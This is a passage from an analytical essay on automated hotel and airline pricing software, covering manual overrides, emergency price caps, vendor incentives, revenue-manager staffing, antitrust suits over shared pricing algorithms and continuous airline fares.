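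Somewhat better evidence suggests that many small hotels still price by hand. TakeUp surveyed nearly 200 owners and managers of inns, guesthouses and similar properties, and 51% made manual price adjustments, according to Hospitality Net's *2025 Voice of Independent Hospitality Report* (2025). TakeUp sells pricing software, so it has an interest in showing that hotels need its product. Some of the 51% may also be adjusting prices that software proposed. Even so, the result makes it hard to claim that manual pricing has disappeared.

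A useful survey would have to count dates and bookings as well as hotels. At the two largest of the nine European hotels, most guests booked within 30 days of arrival. If such a hotel turned on autopilot but excluded the next 30 days, the software would publish about 92% of the coming year's prices, but a manager would still control the prices most guests paid.

### When automatic prices go wrong

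The best-documented problem is that the software, working as intended, raises prices when a wildfire or flood forces people out of their homes and nearby hotels fill up. In California, hotels and other sellers generally may not raise prices by more than 10% after officials declare a state of emergency.

During the wildfires of October 2017, the California Attorney General (2017) wrote to the state's hotel association about this risk. Some hotels had frozen prices in their booking systems during earlier disasters, and the Attorney General urged others to do the same because they might need to override software that raised prices automatically. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta told businesses to "depart from your algorithm" if complying with the law required it (Fortune, 2025).

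Ordinary autopilot settings don't reliably keep prices below the legal maximum during an emergency. Suppose a room costs 200 when officials declare the emergency, so the legal maximum is generally 220. If the hotel had set its own maximum at 400 for holiday weekends, the software could still exceed the legal one. A 15% cap on daily increases would allow 230 on the first day, and even a 5% cap would allow 220.50 by the second. The hotel needs a temporary maximum based on the price before the emergency, and someone has to know about the declaration and enter the new maximum.

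Everhem's *The Hidden Cost of Comfort* describes a hotel's settlement over prices charged between January and April 2025. The hotel reportedly had to pay $216,795 in refunds, $300,000 in civil penalties and $20,000 in investigative costs, and overhaul its automated pricing. This account is second-hand, and the figures need confirmation from court records. If it is accurate, it is a rare case in which a pricing failure led directly to a new control.

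Airbnb's *Smart Pricing during disasters and emergencies* says the company may turn off its automatic pricing in and near an affected area, then notify the hosts. Hosts can still change prices by hand and must follow the law when they do, but thousands of them no longer have to remember to switch off the software. A hotel software vendor could do something similar, though a hotel far from the emergency might object to losing its automatic prices.

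Automatic systems can also leave a price too low. Evotek's *Booking.com Cancels $4K Grand Prix Hotel, Relists for $17K* reports that Booking.com cancelled a reservation at a Montreal property for the 2026 Formula One weekend and relisted the accommodation at more than four times the price. The property blamed a synchronisation error, saying that its software should have switched to event prices after the organisers confirmed the dates and that the automatic link to Booking.com prevented staff from overriding rates there. The property had an interest in calling the low price a mistake, and the report is a repost of another outlet's story. A high minimum price for the race weekend might have prevented the sale if the faulty link had passed it on.

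Some vendors have added controls in response to unusual conditions, even without a publicised error. Sarah McCay Tams reports in *Duetto Launches New Tools To Optimize Hotel Revenue Opportunities* that, during the pandemic, Duetto gave revenue managers a schedule for choosing which customer groups the software priced automatically. A hotel could use it to keep automatic pricing for holidaymakers while a person set prices for corporate guests, whose bookings no longer resembled the previous year's.

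## Vendor incentives and changes in pricing staff, 2010s to 2026

Duetto's schedule let hotels reserve some prices for human approval, but pricing software vendors generally benefit when people approve fewer prices. Hotel companies were also giving each revenue manager more properties, which left less time for approvals. Both the vendors' incentive and the heavier workload favoured automatic publishing, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

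### What vendors sell

Vendors usually sell hotel pricing software by subscription, so to win and keep a customer they have to convince the hotel that it earns more with the software. They often do this by comparing the hotel's revenue before and after it began using the product. Hotel Tech Report's *Why Two Very Different Hotels Reached the Same Outcome* describes two Salzburg hotels that turned on an autopilot from the vendor happyhotel. After about two months, the director of one had a "feeling" that revenue was up 5–10%, though he admitted it was too early to judge. The other hotel had several record months, but demand was high and it might have set records anyway.

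Other figures are larger and harder to check. Hotel Technology News' *30 to 40% of Incremental Hotel Revenue Growth* (2025) credits real-time pricing with raising revenue per available room by 12–18%. HSMAI is a trade association for hotel sales and marketing. The HSMAI Foundation's *State of Hotel Commercial Talent Report* (2025) puts the revenue gain from AI-based systems at 20–30% on one page and 10–17% on the next. Carlson claimed only 2–4%, and Marriott, which at least had comparison hotels, reported 1.4 percentage points. The larger figures show what buyers are told about the software but are not evidence of how much revenue it adds.

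Such comparisons look less impressive when managers ignore recommendations. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise a hotel's revenue by 4%, and following half of them would raise it by 2%. Revenue can easily change by 5% between years for other reasons, so the owner may not notice a 2% gain, but the subscription costs the same. Automatic publishing solves this problem for the vendor even if the recommendations don't improve. It also removes the motive to exaggerate recommendations, a motive that Garcia and colleagues inferred from managers' behaviour.

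Airline vendors use a similar argument. In a customer story from PROS, two managers at JetBlue say that the forecasts in their earlier systems were so unreliable that analysts had to override much of the output. They chose PROS hoping that analysts could adjust forecasts instead of constantly opening and closing fare classes, and so have more time to work with other departments. These were expectations, not results. The story presents overrides as a sign that the previous vendor's product was poor, which may be true at JetBlue. But at the US airline whose analysts inflated their forecasts, overrides raised revenue because they compensated for a faulty pricing rule.

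### Saved labour as a selling point

Revenue Analytics' *The Transformative Power of Automation for Revenue Management Teams* argues that older systems often make managers choose between reviewing every recommended price change and letting the system publish all of them. It says managers who distrust the system find the second choice frightening, "often for good reason", and override the system so often that little automation remains. Revenue Analytics sells a product meant to avoid this problem, but says hotels benefit only if managers trust the tool enough to stop overriding it.

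Revenue Analytics supports its case with data from a large hotel business whose managers each looked after several hotels. They made an average of 11 price changes a day across all their hotels, at about a minute each. The vendor calculated that its automation would make nearly 14 times as many changes and save a team up to 50 hours a month.

The claimed saving of 50 hours a month is doubtful. At a minute each, the original 11 price changes a day would take about four hours in a month of 21 working days. Fourteen times as many is 154 a day, and making the additional 143 by hand would take almost exactly 50 hours a month. The claim therefore seems to include work that nobody was doing. More frequent price changes may well be worth having, but a hotel company that cut staff based on the 50 hours would cut more time than it had saved.

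Duetto's *How to Centralize Pricing Across Multiple Hotels* describes the same shortage and calls time the scarcest resource in a group of ten hotels. It proposes automating routine price updates while people handle strategy and exceptions. *The Multi-Property Revenue Playbook*, also from Duetto, warns that revenue teams are stretched across too many hotels and offers automation to support small teams. A hotel group could also fix this by hiring, but Duetto has no reason to recommend that.

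### Why a vendor might want the customer to decide

A vendor can also benefit from leaving the final decision to the customer, because a manager who accepts a terrible price shares the blame for it. If the software publishes that price without approval, the hotel will probably blame the vendor, much as the Montreal property blamed its software after the Grand Prix booking.

Marriott's *Annual Support* offers hotels several levels of help with revenue management and describes the service as providing "timely, strategic recommendations". This wording leaves the decision with the hotel, at least formally. It is weak evidence that Marriott wants to avoid blame, since consultants call almost all their advice recommendations. Contracts would show who pays for a pricing error, but software vendors rarely make them public.

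Autopilot with price limits suits vendors partly because the hotel chooses the limits and remains responsible for them. This may be one reason vendors offer so many settings for a feature meant to save people work.

### From one hotel to a dozen

Hotels often had their own director of revenue management, who updated prices daily, sometimes in a spreadsheet. Companies then began to share one manager among several hotels, which the industry calls clustering, or to move the work to a central team. Carlson had centralised its forecasting in 2007, and Revenue Analytics' *Revenue Management Trends in Hospitality* (2019) recommended managing revenue above the level of the individual hotel. Marriott's rules of January 2018 let an employee of a management company handle revenue for several of the company's hotels, but only if that person had no other duties, which ruled out general managers and sales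 directors.

Altin, Schwartz and Uysal (2017), in *"Where You Do It" Matters*, compared 602 hotels by their revenue per available room relative to competitors. Hotels that combined different revenue management arrangements, such as in-house staff and outside help, did best, so central control was not obviously better for revenue. The hotels chose and reported their own arrangements, so the mix may not have caused the difference.

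The best staffing figures come from ZS and HSMAI's *Voice of Revenue Managers (VoRM) Benchmarking Study* (2021), which surveyed 145 people in the US and Canada between October and December 2020. It is probably also the source of the 39% override rate that Hospitality Upgrade reported. ZS is a consultancy that manages revenue for more than 650 hotels, so it has an interest in the study's advice to automate "everything". The survey's answers are still useful.

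| | People with one or two hotels | People with more |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 64 | 81 |
| Average number of hotels | 1 | 20 |
| Share of working time spent implementing recommendations | 7% | 7% |
| Price recommendations they said they overrode | 43% | 36% |
| Could make all price changes themselves | 94% | 70% |
| Needed approval from the owner or general manager | 5% | 21% |

The average of 20 hotels is misleading because one analyst reported 624. Without that analyst, the average is about 12, close to the averages for cluster managers (10) and cluster directors (12).

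People with a dozen hotels spent 7% of their time implementing recommendations, the same share as people with one. In a typical 55-hour week, including overtime, that is a little under four hours, or about 19 minutes per hotel for someone with 12. If respondents estimated their time correctly, clustering a dozen hotels under one person cut the time spent implementing recommendations at each hotel by more than 90%.

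Their override rates differed much less. A person with 19 minutes for a hotel cannot have considered anywhere near all its recommendations, so the 36% is presumably a share of those the person looked at. Override rates also seem to depend more on the company than on the number of hotels. The two companies with the most respondents (31 and 23) had average rates of 41% and 55%. Across all the companies, the averages ranged from 10% to 63%, though some had only a few respondents.

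Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that people responsible for several hotels were about four times as likely to need an owner's or general manager's approval for a price change. Clustering moved the pricing expert away from the hotel, and some hotels required local approval of the expert's proposals. The survey doesn't show whether this requirement was new, and cluster managers may simply have worked for more franchised hotels, whose owners insist on it. Either way, a second person still had to approve price changes at a fair number of hotels where the pricing manager had very little time.

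### How many prices one person can check

A manager with 10 hotels, each with 5 types of room on sale for the next 365 nights, is responsible for

10 × 365 × 5 = 18,250 prices.

At five seconds each, looking at all of them once takes about 25 hours. The result depends heavily on how often the software changes its mind:

| What the manager checks | Prices | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One hotel, once a week | 1,825 | 2.5 hours a week |
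| Ten hotels, once a week | 18,250 | 25 hours a week |
| Ten hotels, the next 30 nights, every day | 1,500 | 2 hours a day |
| Ten hotels, every night, every day | 18,250 | 25 hours a day |

The first task fits within the four hours a week that survey respondents spent on recommendations. The second takes more than half of a normal working week, and the last is impossible. The manager could check the next 30 nights every working day, which would cover many of the prices guests are about to pay, but this takes about ten hours a week, more than twice what respondents spent.

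Five seconds is also only enough time to notice that a price looks odd. Finding out whether a concert justifies the price might take a minute, and a manager could check 240 prices this way in four hours, or 1.3% of the total. Under review by exception, if the software flagged 5% of the 18,250 prices each week, checking them for a minute each would take 15 hours. A group with ten hotels needs either very selective alerts or a second manager.

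Managers can get round this by accepting prices in batches, as those at the nine European hotels did, but then they have not considered each price. In *From Operator to Architect* (2026), Sherri Kimes, a professor emerita at Cornell, recommends that revenue managers stop approving the system's prices and instead decide how it should be governed. She suggests, among other things, a weekly 15-minute review of the system's key decisions. For ten hotels that is 90 seconds each, which is enough to audit a few results but not to approve prices. Kimes also estimates that most revenue managers still spend 70–80% of their time on tactical work, so few of them have made the change.

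### The pandemic and the people who left

*Hotel Staffing, Hiring and Rehiring* (2020), a survey by the American Hotel & Lodging Association (AHLA), found that nearly nine in ten US hotels had laid off or furloughed staff by July 2020, and only 37% had brought back at least half of their full-time employees. AHLA also found that in May, 52% expected to stay below their earlier staffing levels until at least the end of 2021. These figures cover all hotel staff, including cleaners and cooks, and no comparable count seems to exist for revenue managers.

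Descriptions of revenue managers' work show some of them covering several hotels or several roles. HSMAI's *Doing More with Less* reports that hotels used to an on-site manager found that one remote worker could often handle several hotels, and that some companies outsourced the job to teams that could manage dozens. Hotels then rehired people who could fill several roles. One director in the ZS survey was spending at least 75% of the time on reservations because the hotel had no reservations agent. In September 2021, Roy Madhok of Real Hospitality Group told a conference that revenue managers generally had several hotels, and that handling five was extremely stressful (Wroten (2021), in *Pandemic Made Hotel Revenue Managers Get More Creative*).

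The software vendor IDeaS expected hotels to keep sharing revenue managers. Its *Cluster FAQs* describes clusters ranging from two or three hotels to 40 and gives saving money as the main motive. It adds that a shared revenue manager is better than none, which is a fair point for small hotels that never had one.

Hilton is the clearest case of staffing and automation changing together. Its central team supported about half the company's hotels, whose owners paid a subscription. During the pandemic, Hilton quickly gave each team member more hotels and halved the owners' fees, and by mid-2021 it had extended new price automation to about 1,700 hotels, according to Hotel News Now's *Hotel Revenue Management Effective When Data, Tech is Prioritized* (2021). The halved fees imply that each person had about twice as many hotels as before, if salaries were nearly the whole cost and Hilton passed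 on exactly what it saved. But Hilton may also have cut fees to subsidise owners who had hardly any guests.

Chris Wilroy, a senior vice president at Hilton, said that a revenue management system could not have priced effectively by itself during the pandemic. Hilton used infection counts, travel restrictions and web traffic to sort markets into five stages of recovery, then chose its commercial response for each stage. People therefore made fewer routine pricing decisions but now made a judgement that affected many hotels at once.

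### Airline office cuts

United Airlines announced cuts later and linked them partly to AI. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, chief financial officer Mike Leskinen said that management headcount was 4% lower than a year earlier and that the airline planned to cut it by another 4% in 2026 (InsiderPH's *A new culture at United Airlines*). AirlineGeeks' *United to Shrink Corporate Workforce* (2025) notes that Lufthansa also linked its planned job cuts by 2030 to AI.

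Leskinen was talking about headquarters managers in general and did not say whether any worked on pricing. The explanation also changed on another earnings call, where United's executives never mentioned AI and instead spoke of "sophisticated technology" and cost discipline, according to Skift's *United's Scott Kirby Warns AI 'Tells You What You Want to Hear'*. A company that already wants to cut costs may find AI a convenient reason to give investors, so these statements provide little evidence about pricing analysts.

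Other evidence on airline analysts is mixed. American had hundreds in the 1980s, and Tom Bacon later said a large airline had about 50, but the two figures may cover different jobs. The airline that let researchers watch it replace its software kept the same number of analysts afterwards. ZS found that airline analysts spend 45% of their time on reactive work such as email, unproductive meetings and reports for executives. An airline could cut much of that work without changing how anyone supervises prices.

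### Which came first

Human approval of prices may have declined because automation made pricing staff unnecessary, because staff cuts forced companies to automate, or because there were more price changes than either the staff or the older software could handle.

If automation made pricing staff unnecessary, companies should have turned on automatic publishing before cutting jobs, and the cuts should not have reduced revenue. If job cuts forced companies to automate, the cuts should have come first, and hotels that kept their managers should have gone on approving prices. If the number of prices grew beyond what staff could check, automation should have spread even where staffing stayed the same, with managers checking as many prices as before but a smaller share of the total.

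American Airlines' experience in the 1980s best fits the explanation that the number of prices outgrew the staff, since the airline had hundreds of analysts and still could not keep up. Marriott's fits fairly well too. It automated availability in 2017, before the pandemic, and in 2018 it required franchised hotels to have someone dedicated to revenue management, which suggests it still considered such people necessary. Hilton's experience only partly supports the idea that staff cuts forced automation, because the company was already investing in the technology.

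Vendors favour the growth explanation. *Unlocking Revenue Potential* (2025), a paper PhocusWire produced for IDeaS, argues that hotels face more data than they can analyse without a strong revenue management system. For hotels, this argument is partly circular because the software creates much of the work that makes manual approval impractical. A 50-room hotel has no more nights to sell than it had in 1995, and its prices change several times a day mainly because software can now change them.

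Labour shortages may have added to the pressure. In North America, 65% of hotels reported shortages in 2025, and labour costs rose by 11.2%, according to BCG (2026). But these figures don't separate pricing staff from housekeepers, and a shortage of housekeepers gives a hotel no direct reason to automate its prices.

The idea that automation made staff unnecessary has the weakest support, because many remaining staff regularly override their systems. In the research that McGoldrick summarises, 79% of respondents also called their technology poorly or critically fragmented, so some managers may be busy moving data between systems that don't work together. In hotels, the pandemic most likely sped up a change that had already begun. A chain could test this by comparing the date each hotel turned on automatic publishing with the dates its manager left or took on more hotels. Marriott and Hilton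 probably have these records.

### Why approval is hard to bring back

A hotel can turn off autopilot in seconds, but it then needs someone to approve the prices. A company with 12 hotels per manager would have to hire 11 more managers for each one it has now to give every hotel its own. If a manager costs $80,000 a year, that adds about $73,000 per hotel. For a 100-room hotel earning $105 per room per night, this is 1.9% of revenue, so a manager would have to earn the hotel about that much more than the software does to cover the added cost. US Airways' analysts added at most 3%, and nobody has shown that hotel managers do as well. Owners used to paying half the old fee for a shared team would also have to agree to pay more.

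Finding the people may be harder than paying them. Wollard points out in *Renewing the Talent Pipeline* that the industry lost staff in 2020 to retirement and other industries as well as to layoffs. Revenue Hub warns that traditional entry-level jobs are declining and that hotels will need new ways to teach the foundations. This is an opinion, but the ZS survey gives it some support. In its small sample, the 12 revenue managers with one or two hotels averaged 4.9 years' experience in the field, while the 28 cluster managers averaged 11.7. Many cluster managers may therefore have learned to price at a single hotel, in a job that is becoming less common. If so, the loss of skill would become visible only when those managers leave.

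There is also evidence against a lasting loss. Central teams can train beginners, and IDeaS's *3 Questions for Centralizing Revenue Management at Limited Service Hotels* recommends that junior analysts handle daily prices for several hotels while senior analysts handle strategy. CoStar quotes someone with four team members who worked their way up and now lead revenue strategy calls. A beginner on such a team may see more kinds of hotel in a year than an on-site manager sees in ten. No published study seems to have measured whether watching software set prices teaches people to recognise a bad price.

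Kimes advises managers to log every override and track whether it was right. This would help a company see which employees still price well, and it would give beginners real decisions to learn from. But the log covers only the prices someone questioned, and a manager with 19 minutes a week for each hotel will not question many.

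## Courts ask whether hotels still set their own prices, 2023 to 2026

A hotel's record of overrides can also become evidence in court. Since 2023, guests have sued several US hotel companies, arguing that rivals may be coordinating prices by following the same pricing software, even if they never talk to each other. The hotels answer that they can reject any price the software proposes. Judges have therefore had to decide how much weight to give that freedom if hotels seldom use it.

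### Why shared software can be a legal problem

US antitrust law lets competitors charge the same price but forbids them to agree on it. Two hotels may both raise their prices for the same boxing match, for example, if each decides separately. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether it did harm.

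Hotels benefit from an agreement because each is otherwise tempted to undercut the other. Suppose two casino-hotels each charge 150 and sell 70 rooms, and each occupied room also brings in 60 from gambling. Each hotel earns 70 × 210, or 14,700. If one cuts its price to 130 and sells 90 rooms, it earns 17,100, while the other falls to 50 rooms and 10,500. If both cut, each sells 75 rooms and earns 14,250. Both earn more if they stay at 150, but each has to trust the other not to cut its price.

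Rival hotels once needed meetings or phone calls to trust each other not to cut prices. The guests argue that a shared vendor can replace those conversations. If both hotels send the vendor their private booking data, and each knows the other will charge what the software recommends, neither has much reason to fear that the other will undercut it.

Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, its dealings with each hotel are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. Without that agreement, there are only ordinary software contracts. Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs must show that the hotels acted alike and offer further evidence that points to an agreement, such as conduct that would make no business sense without one.

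### What the Atlantic City guests allege

The two main suits are *Gibson v. Cendyn*, about Las Vegas, and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, about Atlantic City. Both concern Rainmaker, a group of pricing programs that the hotel software company Cendyn bought in 2019. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, sets out the Atlantic City allegations in detail. The judges had to assume the allegations were true because they were deciding only whether the suit could go ahead.

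According to the guests, each casino-hotel's systems continuously sent Rainmaker its current prices and occupancy, which were not public. The software analysed them along with the same data from competing hotels, calculated an "optimal" rate several times a day and uploaded it automatically to the hotel's system. Both sides agree that the hotel could still change the rate. But the guests say that only selected employees had permission, and that they were supposed to change it only in times of "need and extreme circumstances". They also say that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode the software.

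The guests also allege that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time, a figure they attribute to Cendyn. It may not be comparable with the 84% copying rate at the nine European hotels, where a price changed only when a manager confirmed it. If Rainmaker uploaded its rates automatically, the 90% would include any rates that nobody looked at. But at a hotel with 2,000 prices, it would also mean that staff had changed 200 of them, so a manager may have been reviewing them fairly attentively. The figure also describes Cendyn's clients in general, so individual hotels may have been well above or below it.

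Prices in Atlantic City rose while occupancy fell. Between 2017 and 2019, the accused hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue grew by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them, which implies about 19% more room revenue. US consumer prices rose by roughly 14% over those three years, so general inflation could account for over half of that price increase. One accused hotel, the Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern. Its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. This helps the defence a little, but the Hard Rock opened in 2018, and a new hotel is a poor comparison for established ones.

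The guests' best economic argument is that casinos have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms. In 2019, rooms brought in about 19% of the Atlantic City casino industry's revenue and gambling about 55%. A casino-hotel with falling occupancy would normally be expected to cut its rates and earn the money back from gambling. The court found that the hotels' failure to cut rates supported an inference of collusion, and added that "we can think of no other explanation".

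That goes too far, because the court had just described another explanation. In a market with few sellers, a hotel may keep its price up because rivals would notice a cut and match it. In the example above, a hotel that expects rivals to match a cut compares 14,700 with 14,250 and keeps its price where it is, without any agreement. The court also cites Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker (2019), who found that better demand forecasts can make undercutting more tempting, so pricing software does not always help rivals collude.

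The allegations about what Cendyn told hotels are harder to explain away. The guests say that one of its former vice presidents publicly encouraged casino-hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price, and that Cendyn led discussions with hotel managers about how to avoid price wars, including by using Rainmaker.

### How the appeals treated the right to refuse

The Las Vegas case was the first to reach an appeals court. A Nevada judge dismissed it in May 2024. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other and argued instead that Cendyn's separate contracts with the hotels, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Nevada, rejected that argument in August 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that the judges saw the contracts as ordinary sales that left each hotel able to set its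 own prices, and that the guests had not alleged that hotels had to accept Cendyn's price recommendations.

The freedom to refuse mattered because antitrust law aims to preserve what judges call "independent centers of decision-making". A hotel that must charge the vendor's price no longer decides its own, while one that may refuse can still compete, at least in principle. The Las Vegas hotels won on this point although they allegedly accepted recommendations about as often as those in Atlantic City (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026, *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*). A high acceptance rate therefore did not by itself prove that hotels had given up their freedom to refuse.

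In September 2024 a New Jersey judge dismissed the Atlantic City suit for similar reasons. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, they kept the final say on prices, and the judge saw no allegation that Cendyn had pooled their data. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the decision. It found that the guests had alleged an exchange of private data, and that the adoption dates mattered less than the hotels' continued use of the software after 2018.

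The appeals judges also gave much less weight to the right to refuse recommendations. Quoting a 1942 Supreme Court decision, they wrote that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always charge them. They accepted that the claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations, but thought an agreement was plausible given 90% compliance and the obstacles to overriding.

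| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The vendor's contracts together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with each other through the vendor |
| Alleged acceptance | Similarly high | About 90% of the time |
| Alleged limits on refusing | No duty to accept | Special permission needed; overrides scored |
| Rivals' private data used in recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
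| Result | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Suit revived, July 2026 |

Alston & Bird (2026) say the courts are split, while Arnold & Porter consider the rulings largely reconcilable because the guests alleged different facts. The second view seems better, because the Ninth Circuit had said its analysis might change if Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and the Atlantic City guests alleged something very close to that. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that these suits can survive if the software used a common pool of competitors' private data, and fail if it did not.

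The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. If it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm too. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants, had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The court answered that separate spreadsheets don't pass one station's private data to another.

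### Where the cases stand

On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case, in which guests had asked it to decide whether a vendor's contracts with competing firms could escape the usual antitrust analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. The refusal leaves the lower ruling in place without endorsing it, so the case is over unless someone brings it in a new form.

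The Atlantic City suit went back to the trial court, as A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) reported on 1 September. Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to ask the Supreme Court to step in, but it is unclear whether they did so by early December. No court has found that the hotels fixed prices. If the case continues, the guests will be able to demand internal records, which could show who had permission to override Rainmaker, how often they did it, and what Cendyn did about hotels with poor scores.

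Suits over software from IDeaS could affect many more hotels, because it runs at tens of thousands of properties. Hospitality Net's *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it* describes cases against major hotel brands that use the software. The article appeared before the July ruling, and it is unclear whether those cases were still active in December 2026. Neither appeal decided anything about IDeaS, so the outcome of these cases depends largely on whether the plaintiffs can credibly allege that its recommendations use rivals' private data. A suit over another vendor's software, *Segal v. Amadeus*, failed in an Illinois trial court in March 2026.

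### An override worth keeping but not using

The hotels' legal position is that they set their own prices because they can ignore what the software recommends. Their daily practice may give little support to that position. Hospitality Net calls the override "a button almost no one presses". It also argues that a hotel cannot defend itself by pointing to the software and then claim the price as its own, which slightly misstates the hotels' defence.

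A hotel still has good reason to keep the button that lets staff override prices. Keeping it takes almost no effort, and without it the hotel would lose an argument that helped hotels win in Las Vegas. The vendor benefits too, because it can describe its product as advice. The formal right to approve or reject prices can therefore last long after anyone has stopped reviewing them.

Legal advice may also lead companies to keep human approval in name only. Goerlich and colleagues warn of greater risk if recommendations take effect automatically "instead of requiring human approval at each step". A manager with ten hotels has too many prices to check one by one, so a company that followed the warning literally would probably have managers approve prices in batches. Its records would show that a person approved every price, though nobody had considered most of them.

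The July ruling makes an unused override a weaker defence, because the judges considered how often hotels used it and how hard it was to use. Alston & Bird accordingly list high compliance among the risks for companies that use such software. But a manager could bring a hotel's acceptance rate down to 80% by changing every fifth price by a dollar, without making its pricing any more independent.

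This also conflicts with the advice hotels get from revenue specialists. Marriott, for example, discouraged frequent overrides and tracked them at each hotel. A vendor may score overrides for the same reason, to find hotels that use the system badly. But when the vendor serves competing hotels and uses their private data, the score can look like a way to police an agreement.

### Whether an unused right can restrain a vendor

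An override rate near zero could mean that the hotel's right to refuse is very effective at restraining the vendor, or that nobody at the hotel is checking the prices. Suppose a room is worth 200 and the vendor is considering recommending 300. If the vendor expects the hotel to notice, refuse and perhaps cancel its subscription, it will recommend something close to 200 instead. The hotel then accepts nearly every price because the vendor has already allowed for a possible refusal.

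The threat works only if the hotel would notice a bad price and could easily reject it. The records from the nine European hotels give reason to doubt this, since managers were especially likely to copy a recommendation that had changed a lot. The permissions and scores alleged in Atlantic City would weaken the threat further by making recommendations harder to reject.

The right to refuse a price has a more basic limit in a price-fixing case. It lets a hotel avoid prices that would hurt its own business, but guests need protection from prices that suit all the hotels, and a manager has no obvious reason to reject a high rate that competitors are charging too. The right still has some value for guests because it lets one hotel undercut the others. In the earlier example, a hotel that overrides 150 with 130 raises its earnings from 14,700 to 17,100 until the other responds. But a manager who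 checks only for prices that seem odd will probably miss that opportunity.

### Limits on data and on pressure

The US government has dealt with the same problem in rental housing. Reinhart's *From the Strip to SCOTUS* describes the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. In its August 2024 complaint, the department objected to, among other things, a setting that automatically accepted recommended rents and RealPage's efforts to get landlords to use it.

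The settlement the department announced in November 2025 deals mostly with data. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent, and may train its models on private data only if that data is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the prices of competing landlords, and accept a court-appointed monitor. None of the announced terms requires a person to approve each rent.

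This is probably a better remedy than compulsory approval, which busy landlords could satisfy with a click. A landlord who accepts every recommendation has still delegated the decision, but if the software has no private data on neighbours' current rents, it can't pass that information on. The same reasoning suggests that a hotel that automates its pricing faces less antitrust risk if its vendor keeps each customer's data separate.

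Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* notes that new state and local laws are also shaping the use of pricing software. Under California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, liability depends partly on whether users are free to reject a recommended price. The law covers pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data, including public data. One clause makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and the freedom to reject a price is not an automatic defence. Another prohibits anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price.

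AB 325 does not define coercion. A contract that required a hotel to charge the recommended rate would presumably count, but merely asking a manager to confirm an override presumably would not. Special permissions and override scores like those alleged in Atlantic City fall somewhere in between. The coercion clause gives vendors a reason to make recommendations easy to reject, though the law does not require anyone at the hotel to review a price before it is charged.

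## Airlines adopt machine-learned pricing, 2021 to 2026

While hotels were defending their freedom to reject recommended prices, some airlines began to automate the setting of fares. Previously, analysts had chosen every fare a customer could see, and software had decided which of those fares to offer. Since 2020, software at several airlines has begun to calculate the price itself, using models that learn from sales. Analysts can still intervene, but airlines have published little about what, if anything, analysts approve before a price is offered.

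### Any price between two fares

PhocusWire explains the change to continuous pricing with the example of an airline that has filed fares of $100 and $150. If the $100 fare is open, a customer who would pay $125 can buy it, and the airline gives up $25. If only the $150 fare is open, the customer does not buy, and the airline loses $125 unless someone else takes the seat. Under continuous pricing, the system can charge any amount between the two filed fares.

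The airline doesn't know what a particular customer would pay, so it looks for the price with the best expected result. Suppose that the most customers would pay is spread evenly between $50 and $200, and that the bid price, the value of keeping the seat for someone else, is $50. At a price p, a share (200 − p)/150 of customers will buy, and each sale brings in p − 50 more than the seat is worth. The expected gain per customer is

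(p − 50) × (200 − p) / 150.

Expected earnings above the value of the seat are highest at a price of $125, where they are $37.50. They are $33.33 at either filed fare, so the continuous price earns 12.5% more. But if the bid price is $0 or $100, the best price is $100 or $150 respectively. Those are the filed fares, so continuous pricing adds nothing. An airline with many closely spaced fares also has less to gain than one with two.

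Filed fares still set the ends of the price range, but a customer can pay an amount between them, such as $125, that no person entered. Of the five roles a person can have, the analyst who files the fares has moved from setting each price to setting limits.

PhocusWire traces the mathematics of continuous pricing to a paper that Garrett van Ryzin published about 30 years ago. John McBride of the software vendor PROS says airlines have adopted the practice more slowly than expected because connecting continuous prices to their other systems is slow or costly.

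### Models that learn from sales

Software that sets a price from a continuous range must estimate how the chance of a sale changes with the price, as well as forecast bookings. PROS does this partly with Bayesian statistics, a method for revising an estimate as evidence arrives. For example, a model might start by estimating that 20% of searches at a given price lead to a sale, and give that estimate the same weight as data from 100 searches. If 20 of the next 50 searches lead to a sale, the estimate rises to 40 in 150, or about 27%. The software can then raise the price without anyone changing a forecast.

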